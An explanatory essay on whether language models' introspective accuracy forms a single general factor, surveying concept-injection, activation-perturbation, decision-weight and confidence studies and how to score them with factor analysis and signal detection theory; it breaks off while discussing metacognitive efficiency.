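# Measuring whether introspective accuracy in language models forms a single factor

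## What a single factor of introspective accuracy would be

Introspective accuracy is how well a language model's reports about its own internal states match those states, beyond what anyone could infer from the visible text or from general knowledge. Language models readily report their confidence in an answer and predict what they would say in a given situation. Under some conditions, they also detect that an experimenter has altered their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Researchers have mostly studied these abilities one at a time, which leaves open whether models that do well at one also tend to do well at the others and, if so, whether a single capacity explains it. Psychologists long ago asked the same question about schoolchildren's performance on different tests.

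Whether introspective accuracy forms a single factor matters in practice because it affects which of a model's reports people can trust. Suppose a model attaches a confidence to each of a thousand answers, and about 80% of the answers it marks as 80% certain are right. Someone then asks the same model what it is trying to achieve, and it replies that it wants to help the user. The thousand questions come with an answer key, but nobody has one for a model's goals, let alone for its mood, if it has one. The confidence record is a reason to trust reports about those states only if accuracy about one state goes with accuracy about others.

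In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of work on how models monitor and regulate their own processing, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) raise the prospect of asking models about their beliefs, goals and thought processes instead of analysing their internals with complex procedures. They also ask whether one "global" mechanism serves all of a model's judgements about itself, and they know of no work that has considered the question. They cite early evidence that metacognitive efficiency (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, relative to how well the model did the task) differs between subject areas. If this holds up, evidence that a model judges its history answers well may not show that it judges its chemistry answers well, let alone that it reports its goals accurately.

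Success on one introspective task can be narrow. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave an open model, OLMo 3 32B, nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations while it read one of them, and asked it which one. At the most favourable setting, the model picked the right sentence 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. But a probe, here a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, could recover the location 37.2% of the time even when the network had random weights. The disturbance leaves an easily detected trace, and a model can detect it without having any wider view of its own computation. Rubin and colleagues do not claim that the model lacks this wider view, only that this kind of success cannot establish it.

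### What counts as introspection

"Introspection" needs a precise definition because a model can describe itself correctly without introspecting. Anthropic's study of its own Claude models, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), sets four criteria for introspection.

The description must be *accurate*. Models often fail here, for instance by claiming knowledge that they lack.

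A model's description of its own state must also be *grounded*, meaning that it depends causally on that state, so a different state would have produced a different description. If a model calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because it learned the phrase in training, the description is correct but not grounded. Lindsey tests for grounding by concept injection, which involves adding a vector for a known concept to the model's activations and then asking the model what it detects.

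*Internality* requires the state to influence the description inside the network, not through text the model has already written. If an experimenter makes a model obsess over a concept, the model may recognise the obsession after writing a few sentences, but so would any reader of those sentences. Internality is close to what others call privileged access, which is information a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same visible evidence lacks.

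The last criterion, *metacognitive representation*, requires a model to represent the fact that it is in a given state before it reports that state. Suppose a network is stimulated so that it tends to say "love", then asked what it is thinking about. It begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes "love" the next word. The answer is accurate, grounded and internal, but it fails Lindsey's criterion because the network did not represent the fact "I am thinking about love" before the word appeared. To test for such a representation, he asks a question that the injected concept cannot answer by itself, such as whether the model notices an unexpected thought. A tendency to say "love" does not produce a "yes". He concedes that his experiments provide only indirect evidence of these representations.

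Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) adopt all four criteria in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, and argue that a model detecting an anomaly in its own activations can count as introspection if the model's report meets them. But Lindsey's usage is too narrow here in one respect. He would reserve "introspection" for access to current states and use "self-modelling" for predictions such as "in situation X, I would answer Y". Leaving such predictions out of a battery (a set of tests given to the same models) would prejudge part of the question, because the correlations could reveal whether accuracy in self-modelling is related to accuracy about current states. "Internal state" therefore has to cover dispositions and upcoming outputs as well as currently active states.

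Some philosophers deny that any of this is introspection. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that language models lack the persisting subject that introspection needs, that their self-reports rest on information that could equally support judgements about some other system, and that mere self-monitoring is too common in complex systems to count as introspection. These objections bear on whether the reports amount to self-knowledge, but the reports' accuracy can still be measured, because a system with no self can still describe its states correctly or incorrectly.

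### From school marks to factors

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. To compute it, we first standardise each score by expressing it as a distance above or below the average, in units of the typical spread (the standard deviation). We then multiply each person's two standardised scores and average the products. If the people who are above average on one test are mostly above average on the other, the products are mostly positive and so is the correlation. If the two tests are unrelated, the positive and negative products cancel and the correlation is near zero.

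In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman correlated six measures of boys at one school: their examination results in classics, French, English and mathematics, a ranking of their musical talent, and a test of how finely they could tell two pitches apart. The four school subjects correlated with one another by 0.71 on average. More surprisingly, pitch discrimination, which seems to depend on the ear, correlated with the four subjects by 0.57 on average, and musical talent by 0.55. The sample was tiny; for pitch, Spearman kept only the twenty-two boys who took music lessons. All fifteen correlations were positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold.

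Spearman's explanation was that all six measures drew on something in common. In modern terms he proposed a factor: an unobserved variable that explains why scores on several tests rise and fall together. A factor on which every test in the battery depends to some degree is a general factor. Now put language models in place of the boys, and in place of the school subjects put tests of introspective accuracy: one on confidence, one on upcoming outputs, one on injected concepts, and so on. The one-factor model for such a table is

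score = loading × factor + specific part + error

or, for model *i* on test *j*,

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j F_i + s_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here $F_i$ is model *i*'s level on the factor, and the loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly test *j* depends on the factor. The specific part is any lasting skill or weakness the model has on that test alone. The error is random and would differ if someone reran the test.

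Under this model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. If confidence has a loading of 0.6 and injected concepts a loading of 0.5, the two tests should correlate at 0.30. The correlation between standardised scores is the average of their product. When that product is expanded using the model's equations for the two scores, every term containing a specific part or an error averages to zero, because the model assumes these are uncorrelated with the factor and with each other. The remaining term is 0.6 × 0.5 × the average of $F^2$, and that average is 1 because the factor is standardised.

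The same rule fits Spearman's data on schoolboys fairly well. Their loadings on a single factor are 0.96 for classics, 0.88 for French, 0.80 for English, 0.75 for mathematics, 0.67 for pitch and 0.65 for music. The product of any two loadings is within about 0.06 of the corresponding observed correlation. For French and music, for example, both are 0.57.

With a correlation of 0.30, a model's score on the confidence test says little about its score on the other test. If a model is one standard deviation above average on the confidence test, its expected score on the other is 0.30 standard deviations above average, and the range of likely results around that estimate is only about 5% narrower than it would be without the confidence score. With loadings of 0.9 on both tests, the correlation would be 0.81 and the range would shrink by about 41%. A general factor could therefore exist and still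 be of little practical use, so the size of the loadings matters as much as the existence of the factor.

### One capacity, a few clusters or many channels

Three hypotheses are worth keeping apart.

If introspective accuracy is one general capacity, models differ in how well they read their own states, whichever states they are asked about. Every test loads on the same factor, and the correlation between any two tests is roughly the product of their loadings. This is the most favourable case for learning about a model's goals from its reports, but researchers have no answer key for goals. They therefore cannot easily add goal reports to the battery, and the loading of those reports remains unknown. Applying the factor to goal reports would mean extrapolating from the states that researchers can check.

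On the hypothesis of a few clusters, reports fall into families. Several tests of confidence might correlate at 0.5 with one another, as might several tests of injected concepts, while correlations between the two families sit near zero. Each family then has a group factor, one that some of the tests share but not all. Spearman's own theory changed in a similar way after later researchers, beginning with Cyril Burt, found pairs of mental tests that correlated much more strongly than a single common factor allowed. Spearman reluctantly accepted group factors alongside the general one. If introspective accuracy has this structure, good results on one test could justify trust in other reports from the same family, so the case for trusting reports about goals would depend largely on which family, if any, they belong to.

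The hypothesis of many narrow channels holds that each kind of report has its own route from state to words, and that how well one route works does not predict how well another works. If so, the correlations between scores should be close to zero after controlling for other influences on them. Lindsey considers something like this the most mundane explanation of his results, with several circuits each supporting one narrow ability and some perhaps relying on mechanisms unrelated to introspection. He cites earlier work on how a model distinguishes familiar people and things from unfamiliar ones. The circuit that makes this distinction appeared to run separately from the circuits that retrieve the facts. Such a circuit might support good confidence reports but would not help with other kinds of report.

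Some findings already count somewhat against a very simple general capacity. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models can detect that someone has injected a concept even when they cannot reliably identify it. Their wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Accuracy can therefore differ even between two questions about the same disturbance. *Me, Myself, and $\pi$* (2026) tests frontier models on a purpose-built benchmark and concludes that they have privileged access to their own behaviour, but that introspective performance "does not trivially transfer across models or tasks". Neither result rules out a general factor, because a model could pass one test and fail another even if the factor had moderate loadings. Distinguishing moderate loadings from none requires scores for many models on many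 tests.

The hypotheses can also be combined, with a weak general factor underlying several clusters. Positive correlations among all the tests (a positive manifold) would not prove that there is one capacity, because overlapping narrow abilities can produce them too.

### Differences between models, and what happens inside one

A factor describes how the members of a group differ, but it is easily mistaken for a thing inside each member that causes its performance. Spearman was careful to avoid this mistake, at least at first. He wrote that a correlation showed "something common" to two series, and that finding out what that something was would be "a later and very different task". His example was two men whose wealth rises and falls together because both hold shares in the same stock.

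In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden accept that an unobserved variable can cause differences in test scores between people. But they deny that models of such differences support causal claims about an individual person unless the models explicitly represent the processes inside that person. The philosophical objection, which Weinberger pressed in 2015, is that a cause of test scores must act inside somebody. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credits him with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind the usual causal talk are. For language models, both sides can agree that a well-fitting factor is not, by itself, evidence of a shared circuit.

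A factor analysis could find no general factor even if every model in the sample had the same all-purpose mechanism for reading its own states. If that mechanism worked equally well in each model, $F_i$ would be the same for all of them and would contribute nothing to any correlation. According to *Integrating Intra and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, research on individual differences looks only at deviations from the average, and a capacity that every model has to the same degree produces no deviations.

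For the same reason, a high score on the factor is high only relative to the other models' scores. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best in Lindsey's experiments, but even at the best layer and injection strength, they detected and named the injected concept only about 20% of the time.

Those experiments also hint at the opposite case, in which models rank similarly on two abilities that rely on different mechanisms. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best both at noticing injected concepts and at noticing when an experimenter had written part of their reply. If this pattern held across more models, it would raise the correlation between the two tests. But in these two models, the first ability was most sensitive to interference about two-thirds of the way through the network, and the second was most sensitive earlier. Lindsey takes this as a sign that the two abilities use different processes.

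## Choosing internal states whose true values are known

To learn whether models rank similarly across introspective tasks, researchers must score the models' reports against the true values of the states reported. They can get these values in three ways. They can create the state themselves, by altering the model's activations or fine-tuning the model. They can have the model act, then compare its report with what it did. If neither is possible, they can use a probe to read the state from the activations, though this gives only an estimate. Created states have the most reliable true values, but they are also the least like those that arise in ordinary use, which doesn't involve, for example, adding a vector for "bread" to a model's middle layers.

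A broad test battery should use all three sources, because a factor found among artificial states may not extend to natural ones. The table lists six kinds of state.

| Kind of state | Source of the true value | Question | Control condition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected concept | The experimenter adds a known concept's vector | Do you detect an injected thought, and what is it about? | Runs without an injection; unrelated yes-or-no questions | The vector may push the model towards "yes", or towards the concept's name |
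| Noise, dropout or another alteration | The experimenter chooses what to alter, where and how strongly | Did anything change? Where? What kind of change? | Runs without an alteration; random changes that do equal damage | The model may notice only that something is odd |
| Confidence in an answer | Whether the answer is right, or how often the model repeats it | How likely is your answer to be right? | Another model judges the same answer | An outsider can often see that a question is hard |
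| Upcoming output | The experimenter runs the prompt and records the output | What would you answer? | Another model makes the same prediction | The model may simply work out its answer and describe that |
| Learned preference or decision weight | The model's choices after fine-tuning on random weights | How heavily do you weigh each attribute? | The same model before fine-tuning | Fine-tuning may teach the description along with the preference |
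| Affective state | A probe's reading of the activations | How would you rate your mood? | A classifier that sees only the text | The probe may track the topic or tone of the conversation |

### Concept injection, step by step

Suppose the concept is "bread". In Lindsey's procedure, the experimenter gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records the activations at one layer, just before the reply begins. Those activations reflect much besides bread, including the mere fact that someone has asked to hear about something. The experimenter therefore records them for many other words as well and subtracts the average:

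$$v_{\text{bread}} = h_{\text{bread}} - \bar{h}_{\text{other words}}$$

Then, in a new conversation, the experimenter tells the model that someone may inject thoughts into its network, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. From just before that question until the end of the reply, the software adds the vector at the same layer, so that the activations $h$ become $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is the injection strength. The model typically failed to notice weak injections, while strong ones dominated its reply. With the "vegetables" vector, for example, it said that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". In one of the odder failures, the model responded to the "ocean" vector by saying that the ocean remained calm, after denying that it detected anything.

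A second model grades each reply. A reply succeeds if it is coherent and claims to detect an injected concept before correctly naming it. Requiring the claim to come first enforces Lindsey's internality criterion. Lindsey also checked for unfounded claims of detection. In 100 trials without an injection, the production Claude models never claimed to detect one. Injecting concepts did not make Claude Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions that it would normally answer "no".

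Lindsey used the same vectors in three other tasks. In the first, he injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it to name the word it was thinking about and, separately, to copy the sentence. A model passes if it can do both. In the second, he wrote a random word as the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually called the word an accident, but Opus 4.1 did so less often if Lindsey had injected the word's vector before the forced reply. Injecting it afterwards did not have this effect. In the third, he told the model to think about something, such as aquariums, while copying a sentence, and measured how strongly its activations represented it. This task does not belong in a battery of reports because it tests control, and Lindsey allows that it may not require introspection.

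Asking a yes-or-no question does not fully solve the problem of the "love" example, because the vector can also push the model towards "yes". *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that the apparent success of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, at yes-or-no detection came entirely from a shift towards "yes" whatever the question. Yet the same model could identify which of ten sentences had received an injection up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, which a shift towards "yes" cannot explain. Opus 4.1 showed no such shift in Lindsey's check, but researchers need to test for it in every model they add to a battery.

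As a further precaution, researchers can remove the vector before asking. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected a concept only while the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed an earlier exchange, so the model could detect it only by using what it had stored from that exchange. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. A researcher using only the plain question would have concluded that the model detected almost nothing.

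### Open-Weight Masked Introspection

An injected concept usually corresponds to a word, which complicates matters when the model's report is also in words. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026) presents a test that uses alterations that mostly have no name. Its software runs the model on an ordinary benchmark question, first normally and then with one component altered, and asks the model whether its computation changed. The component may be a point in the residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads and adds to), an attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens), or a feature identified by a sparse autoencoder (a tool for splitting activations into simpler parts). The software can set the component to zero, rescale it, add noise to it or replace it.

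Ferrara compares the model's answers with those from three other conditions:

- In *sham runs*, the model gets the same questions with nothing altered. A model that always claims a change will be right on every altered run and wrong on every sham, so its ability to tell them apart is zero.
- *Impact-matched random perturbations* push the same point in a random direction, with the strength set so that the model's next-token probabilities shift by as much as they do under the real alteration. Earlier studies matched the length of the vector instead. But a random vector of equal length usually does less damage, so a model might pass by noticing the severity.
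- A *text-only observer*, an unaltered copy of the model, sees only the visible record and answers the same questions in the third person. If it does as well as the altered model, the report contained nothing private.

Ferrara tested eight open models from seven families, with between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters, and none beat chance. His main measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen sham, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the AUROC was about 0.5007. An equivalence test, used to limit how large an effect could be given the data, put any advantage below 0.15 percentage points. Ferrara also tried attention heads, autoencoder features and layers from 8 to 31 in three of the models and got the same result.

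Ferrara then checked that a different result was possible. After fine-tuning to report such changes, one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, using directions absent from its training. He also tried a linear probe on the activations of two models. It detected the alteration with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy at the altered layer, and without error at later layers. The networks therefore contained information about the alteration that their answers did not reflect.

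This null result is stronger for the two models that supplied all 11,216 pairs. The other six contributed between 10 and 88 pairs each in the main comparison, far too few for a comparable bound. Ferrara also says that he achieved true impact matching in only one model and ran the weakest of the three observers he had planned. Those gaps would matter for a positive result, but they matter little here because the reports already failed the easier comparison with shams.

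The yes-or-no format probably hid some information, because answers that hardly ever vary cannot reveal much about what a model has detected. Qwen2.5-7B answered "no change" on every altered and sham run that Ferrara could score. But its stated confidence in that answer averaged 0.62 on altered runs and 0.86 on shams, and separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647. Mistral 7B claimed a change on about 95% of altered runs and 90% of shams.

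### Why models notice dropout and noise

Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, report an apparently opposite result. They showed a model two sentences, disturbed its activations on the tokens of one, and asked which sentence they had disturbed. They used either dropout, which sets each entry of a vector to zero with some probability and scales up the rest, or Gaussian noise, which adds a small random number to every entry. All eight of their open models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, reached about 80% accuracy or better once the disturbance was strong enough, and most were perfect.

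The models also did fairly well when shown a single sentence and asked whether it had been disturbed. None said "yes" to more than 12.6% of undisturbed sentences. At the highest strength in the range that Fornasiere and colleagues used, most said "yes" to at least 66% of sentences with dropout and 95.9% of those with noise. Telling dropout from noise was much harder, and only two Qwen models got better at recognising both as the strength rose. To check that models were not simply picking the disturbed sentence, the researchers asked easy questions about content, such as which sentence was about animals. Accuracy stayed above 95% throughout the range.

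Part of the difference from Ferrara's result must come from the size of the disturbance. He altered one component at one layer, while Fornasiere and colleagues altered the output of every attention and feed-forward block across a whole sentence. Depth may matter too. Disturbing only the first third of the layers worked slightly better than disturbing them all, and Hahami and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B could locate only early injections. Ferrara's main battery altered layer 16, which is around the middle in most of his models. But depth doesn't fully explain the difference, since he also altered layers as early as layer 8 in three of his models.

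How the question is asked probably matters at least as much. A choice between two sentences gives the model something to compare and prevents it from answering "no" out of habit. Fornasiere and colleagues also read the answer from the most likely next token, whereas Ferrara's models had to write a structured reply, which some often failed to do. Llama 3.1 8B is the most informative case because it appears in all three studies. It performed at chance on Ferrara's yes-or-no question and was among the weaker models on the yes-or-no question from Fornasiere and colleagues, but it did well in both studies that asked it to locate a disturbance.

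*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) may explain the habitual "no". It reports that certain features late in the network promote "no" by default, and that an injected concept produces a "yes" by activating earlier features that suppress them. Removing the directions associated with refusals substantially improved detection. Ferrara's small alterations may have registered without overcoming such a default. That would fit Qwen2.5-7B's unchanging answer and falling confidence, but nobody has tested this explanation.

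Ferrara's own data suggest that the type of disturbance also matters. One of his models, GLM-4-9B, reported a change on 4 of 88 sham runs and 6 of 90 runs with the targeted alteration, but on 38% of runs with a random push. He treats these rates as weak evidence because they do not come from matched pairs, and he interprets them as showing that reports respond to disturbance in general. On that reading the two studies are compatible, because models can detect damage to their processing and Fornasiere and colleagues damaged it considerably.

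Noticing damage may not amount to introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their internal states from manipulation of their input. They suggest that the models were detecting anomalies of any kind. However, Fornasiere and colleagues ruled out, for most of their models, the explanation that disturbed sentences merely looked less probable. A battery could go further by including oddly worded sentences among the options. It could also follow Zou and colleagues, who ask whether and where a disturbance occurred, and score correct "none" answers separately from correct positions.

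Neither set of results suits a factor analysis, because the models barely differ. Every model was at chance on Ferrara's test, and most were perfect at locating dropout and noise. A useful test needs intermediate difficulty. Fornasiere and colleagues worked out a suitable range of strengths for each model separately, starting where that model began to respond. That suited their purpose, but in a battery it would remove some of the differences that the researchers want to measure. Giving every model the same amount of noise would not work either, because the highest usable level was 0.004 in one model and 0.27 in another. Ferrara's impact matching suggests setting the strength so that each model's next-token probabilities shift by the same amount, then measuring how much the reports differ.

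### Learned decision weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created a state that is much closer to ordinary use. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a condo. Each option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each character had five random weights between −100 and +100. The character chose whichever option had the higher total

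$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the option's standardised value on attribute $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data, and because they were random, common sense was no guide to them. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

After fine-tuning, the models made 50 new choices for each character, and a logistic regression on those choices recovered the weights they were using. These learned weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The models' reports are compared with the learned weights because a model that had learned slightly wrong weights should get credit for reporting the ones it used. In separate conversations, where the models could not look back at their choices, the researchers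 asked how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01.

This is good evidence that the reports were accurate, but weaker evidence of how the models produced them. Plunkett and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on the choices may also have taught the models to describe the weights without introspection. The weights also belong to characters the model is playing, so it is debatable how far they count as the model's own preferences. Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to about 0.75. It also helped with characters absent from the fine-tuning, for which the models relied on their own assumptions. For GPT-4o, the correlation for these characters rose from 0.46 to 0.71. The researchers did not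 test whether the benefit extends beyond choices of this kind.

Adding this test to a battery would be laborious. The correlation of 0.54 is calculated across 500 attributes within one model, so it provides only one score. A factor analysis would also need a score for every other model, each fine-tuned on the same 5,000 choices.

### Confidence, upcoming outputs and moods

Confidence is much easier to test, since any benchmark with an answer key will do. But whether an answer is correct depends on the world as much as on the model. Plunkett and colleagues exclude confidence judgements from their subject for this reason, since a model could correctly judge its answer by rereading it or using common sense, without knowing anything about its internal operations. One remedy is to ask the question many times and use the share of replies that agree as the true value. A model that confidently repeats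 the same mistake would then get credit for reporting high confidence. Correctness and agreement measure different things, and a battery could usefully include both. With either measure, another model should judge the same answers to show how much an outsider could have known.

The true value is clearest for a model's upcoming outputs, because the experimenter can run the prompt and see them. Binder and colleagues (2024) found that models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models could. *Me, Myself, and π* makes a similar comparison without fine-tuning and finds a modest advantage for self-prediction (p = 0.021). But the advantage could come from similarity alone. Song and colleagues, cited by Lindsey, found that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that being the same model adds nothing beyond that similarity. The control should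 therefore be a closely similar model, such as another version from the same family. Even a clear advantage might mean only that the model worked out its answer and then described it, which Plunkett and colleagues call a very limited kind of introspection.

Moods are the hardest case because nobody can impose one with certainty or check it against behaviour. Experimenters usually find a direction in activation space that separates, for example, sad passages from cheerful ones. They then compare the model's position along that direction with the model's own ratings, much as Martorell and Bianchi (2026) did in tracking emotive states across conversations. But a sad conversation could shift both the position and the rating without any link between the two. Singh and colleagues re-examined a task in which models predict labels derived from their own hidden states, and found that classifiers with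 access only to the input did just as well. A mood test needs the same comparison with input-only classifiers, and ideally conversations in which the text stays fixed while the experimenter shifts the activations.

### Five versions of one test

Even if every test were sound, the mix of tests could affect whether introspective accuracy appears to form a single factor. A battery of eight tests might contain five versions of concept injection with different lists of words, and one test each of confidence, upcoming output and decision weights. If the injection tests correlate with one another at 0.6 and every other pair correlates at 0.1, the average correlation over all 28 pairs is 0.28. Using only one of the injection tests would lower the average to 0.10, with no change in the models.

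In the larger battery, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance would mostly measure how well a model detects injected concepts. Its correlation would be 0.82 with each injection test and only 0.18 with each of the others. Calling it "introspective accuracy" would therefore be a mistake, although it would also look like a general factor, since it would account for 43% of the variance and correlate positively with every test.

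Including only one test of each kind would avoid this, but it would also make clusters impossible to detect, since a cluster needs at least two tests. A better design includes several tests of each kind, with the same number per kind, and makes them differ in more than their word lists.

The designer must still decide what counts as one kind. There is a reason to count concept injection and noise separately for now, even though in both cases the experimenter disturbs the activations and asks what the model noticed. Fornasiere and colleagues found that an OLMo model could locate noise and dropout better than chance before any fine-tuning, whereas *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a circuit for detecting injected concepts that is absent from the base model.

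Detecting an injection and identifying it may also need separate tests, since Lederman and Mahowald found that success at one did not always come with success at the other. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 versions of their prompt and compared how well a model detected injections with how well it identified the injected concept. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, prompts that improved detection tended to improve identification too (correlation 0.68). In two larger models the correlations were 0.23 and 0.19, neither significant. These figures compare prompts within one model, so they cannot show whether models that are good at detection are also good at identification. They do suggest grouping tests by how their scores correlate, and treating any grouping based on the tests' descriptions as provisional.

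## Scoring introspective accuracy and its measurement error

A factor analysis needs one number for each model on each test. If that number is the percentage of correct answers, a model can score well without any access to its own states. For example, a model that continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time can always predict "even" for its next output and be right 80% of the time. A good score gives no credit for shortcuts like this and is precise enough to distinguish real differences between models from noise.

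### Separating sensitivity from a habit of saying yes

Suppose two models each face 100 trials with an injected concept and 100 without. Model A says "yes" on 69 of the injected trials and 31 of the others, while model B says "yes" on 40 of the injected trials and 2 of the others. Both are right on 138 of the 200 trials, or 69%. But when B says "yes", it is right 40 times out of 42, compared with 69 out of 100 for A. B is better at telling the two kinds of trial apart, and its accuracy is no higher than A's only because it rarely says "yes".

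Signal detection theory separates these two influences. It assumes that each trial gives the model some amount of evidence for an injection, and that the model says "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold. If the evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread on both kinds of trial, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the hit rate (the share of injected trials on which the model says "yes") and $F$ is the false-alarm rate (the same share for trials without an injection). The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.02) = -2.05$. Model A's $d'$ is about 1.0 and model B's is −0.25 + 2.05 = 1.8. Moving the threshold changes $H$ and $F$ but not $d'$. With a threshold halfway between the two averages, B would have been right on 82% of trials.

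The AUROC, which Ferrara used, needs no threshold, but the model must give graded answers, such as a probability of "yes". Under the same assumptions, it equals the normal probability below $d'/\sqrt{2}$, which is 0.76 for A and 0.90 for B. Graded answers are useful because a model can say "no" every time while its confidence varies, as Ferrara's Qwen2.5-7B did. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern inside two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. On trials where these models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" probability in their middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as on control trials, before later layers suppressed it. However, scoring that ratio would measure the model's internal state rather than its reports.

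False alarm rates need to be measured as carefully as hit rates. Neither of these models claimed an injection on any control trial, but Lederman and Mahowald ran only 30 controls for Qwen and 50 for Llama. A false alarm rate of zero makes $d'$ infinite, so researchers usually add half a false alarm and one trial to the counts. Zero false alarms then becomes a rate of 1.6% with 30 trials and 0.5% with 100. If two models had equal hit rates, the one with 100 controls would get a $d'$ about 0.44 higher only because it had more controls. A battery should therefore use the same large number of control trials for every model.

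Controls without an injection also don't measure how much an injection can shift answers towards "yes". Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen other questions while injecting concepts. At layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen said on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and on 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Its detection rate at that layer, averaged over strengths, was 53.9%. This gives a $d'$ of about 2.2 using the false-alarm rate from the 30 controls, but only about 0.65 using the rate from the question about hands. The comparison is rough because the 29% comes from one strength, but the choice of control clearly has a large effect. At many other layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself.

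### Detecting a change and naming it

Lindsey counts a trial as a success only if the model both detects the injection and names the concept. This is a sensible standard for demonstrating introspection but a poor score for factor analysis, because models that differ greatly in detection and naming can get the same score. A model that detects half of the injections and names the concept in a fifth of those succeeds on 10% of trials, as does a model that detects an eighth and names the concept in four-fifths of those.

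Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts at many layers to compare how often models detect an injection with how often they also name the right concept. Qwen's detection rate peaked at 53.9%, but the share of trials on which it also named the right concept peaked at only 13.9%. Llama's peaks were 31.7% and 12.9%. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, regardless of the concept injected.

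Lower naming rates could mean only that naming is harder, so Lederman and Mahowald looked for changes that affected one ability more than the other. Writing the injected word into the model's earlier reply raised the naming rate more than the detection rate at every layer in both models. In Qwen, the largest gains were 17.7 percentage points for naming and 11.4 for detection. When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen's detection rate barely changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often for injections at layer 50 or later. This suggests that the vector itself supplied many of the correct names, which is another reason to remove it before the model answers.

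There is some evidence that models have information about which concept was injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked their model to pick the injected concept from a list of nine, and measured how much information its answers gave about the right one. The score ranges from 0 bits, if the answers are unrelated to the concept, to 3.17 bits, if they are always right. It was between 0.52 and 1.66 bits across all 24 versions of the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald object that this method does not clearly distinguish recognising a concept from merely being more likely to say it. Either way, information in bits is a good score for naming, since a model that always picks "apple" gets zero.

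Detection rates also depend on whether incoherent replies are counted. Lederman and Mahowald left them out, which is reasonable for studying how detection works, but in a battery the same rule would inflate the score of a model that mostly produced nonsense. If only a tenth of a model's replies are coherent and it detects the injection in half of those, its detection rate is 50% under their rule and 5% if every trial counts.

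### Scoring confidence

A model's confidence tends to separate right answers from wrong ones better when the questions are easier for it. No one can predict which guesses will be right, so a model that guesses often will look worse at judging its answers than one that rarely guesses, even if its judgement is equally good. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, therefore argue for a measure of efficiency that does not depend on how well someone did the task. Without such a measure, a correlation between confidence scores and other scores might only show that some models answer more questions correctly.

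The usual solution starts by treating high confidence as a "yes" to the question "Is my answer right?". High confidence in a right answer is then a hit, and high confidence in a wrong one is a false alarm. Meta-$d'$ is the $d'$ on the original task at which someone who made perfect use of the evidence would produce these hit and false-alarm rates. Metacognitive efficiency is the ratio

$$\text{M-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

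Suppose one model has a $d'$ of 2.0 and a meta-$d'$ of 1.2, and another has a $d'$ of 1.0 and a meta-$d'$ of 0.9. The first model's confidence is a better guide to which answers are right, but its efficiency (meta-$d'$ divided by $d'$) is 0.6, compared with 0.9 for the second.

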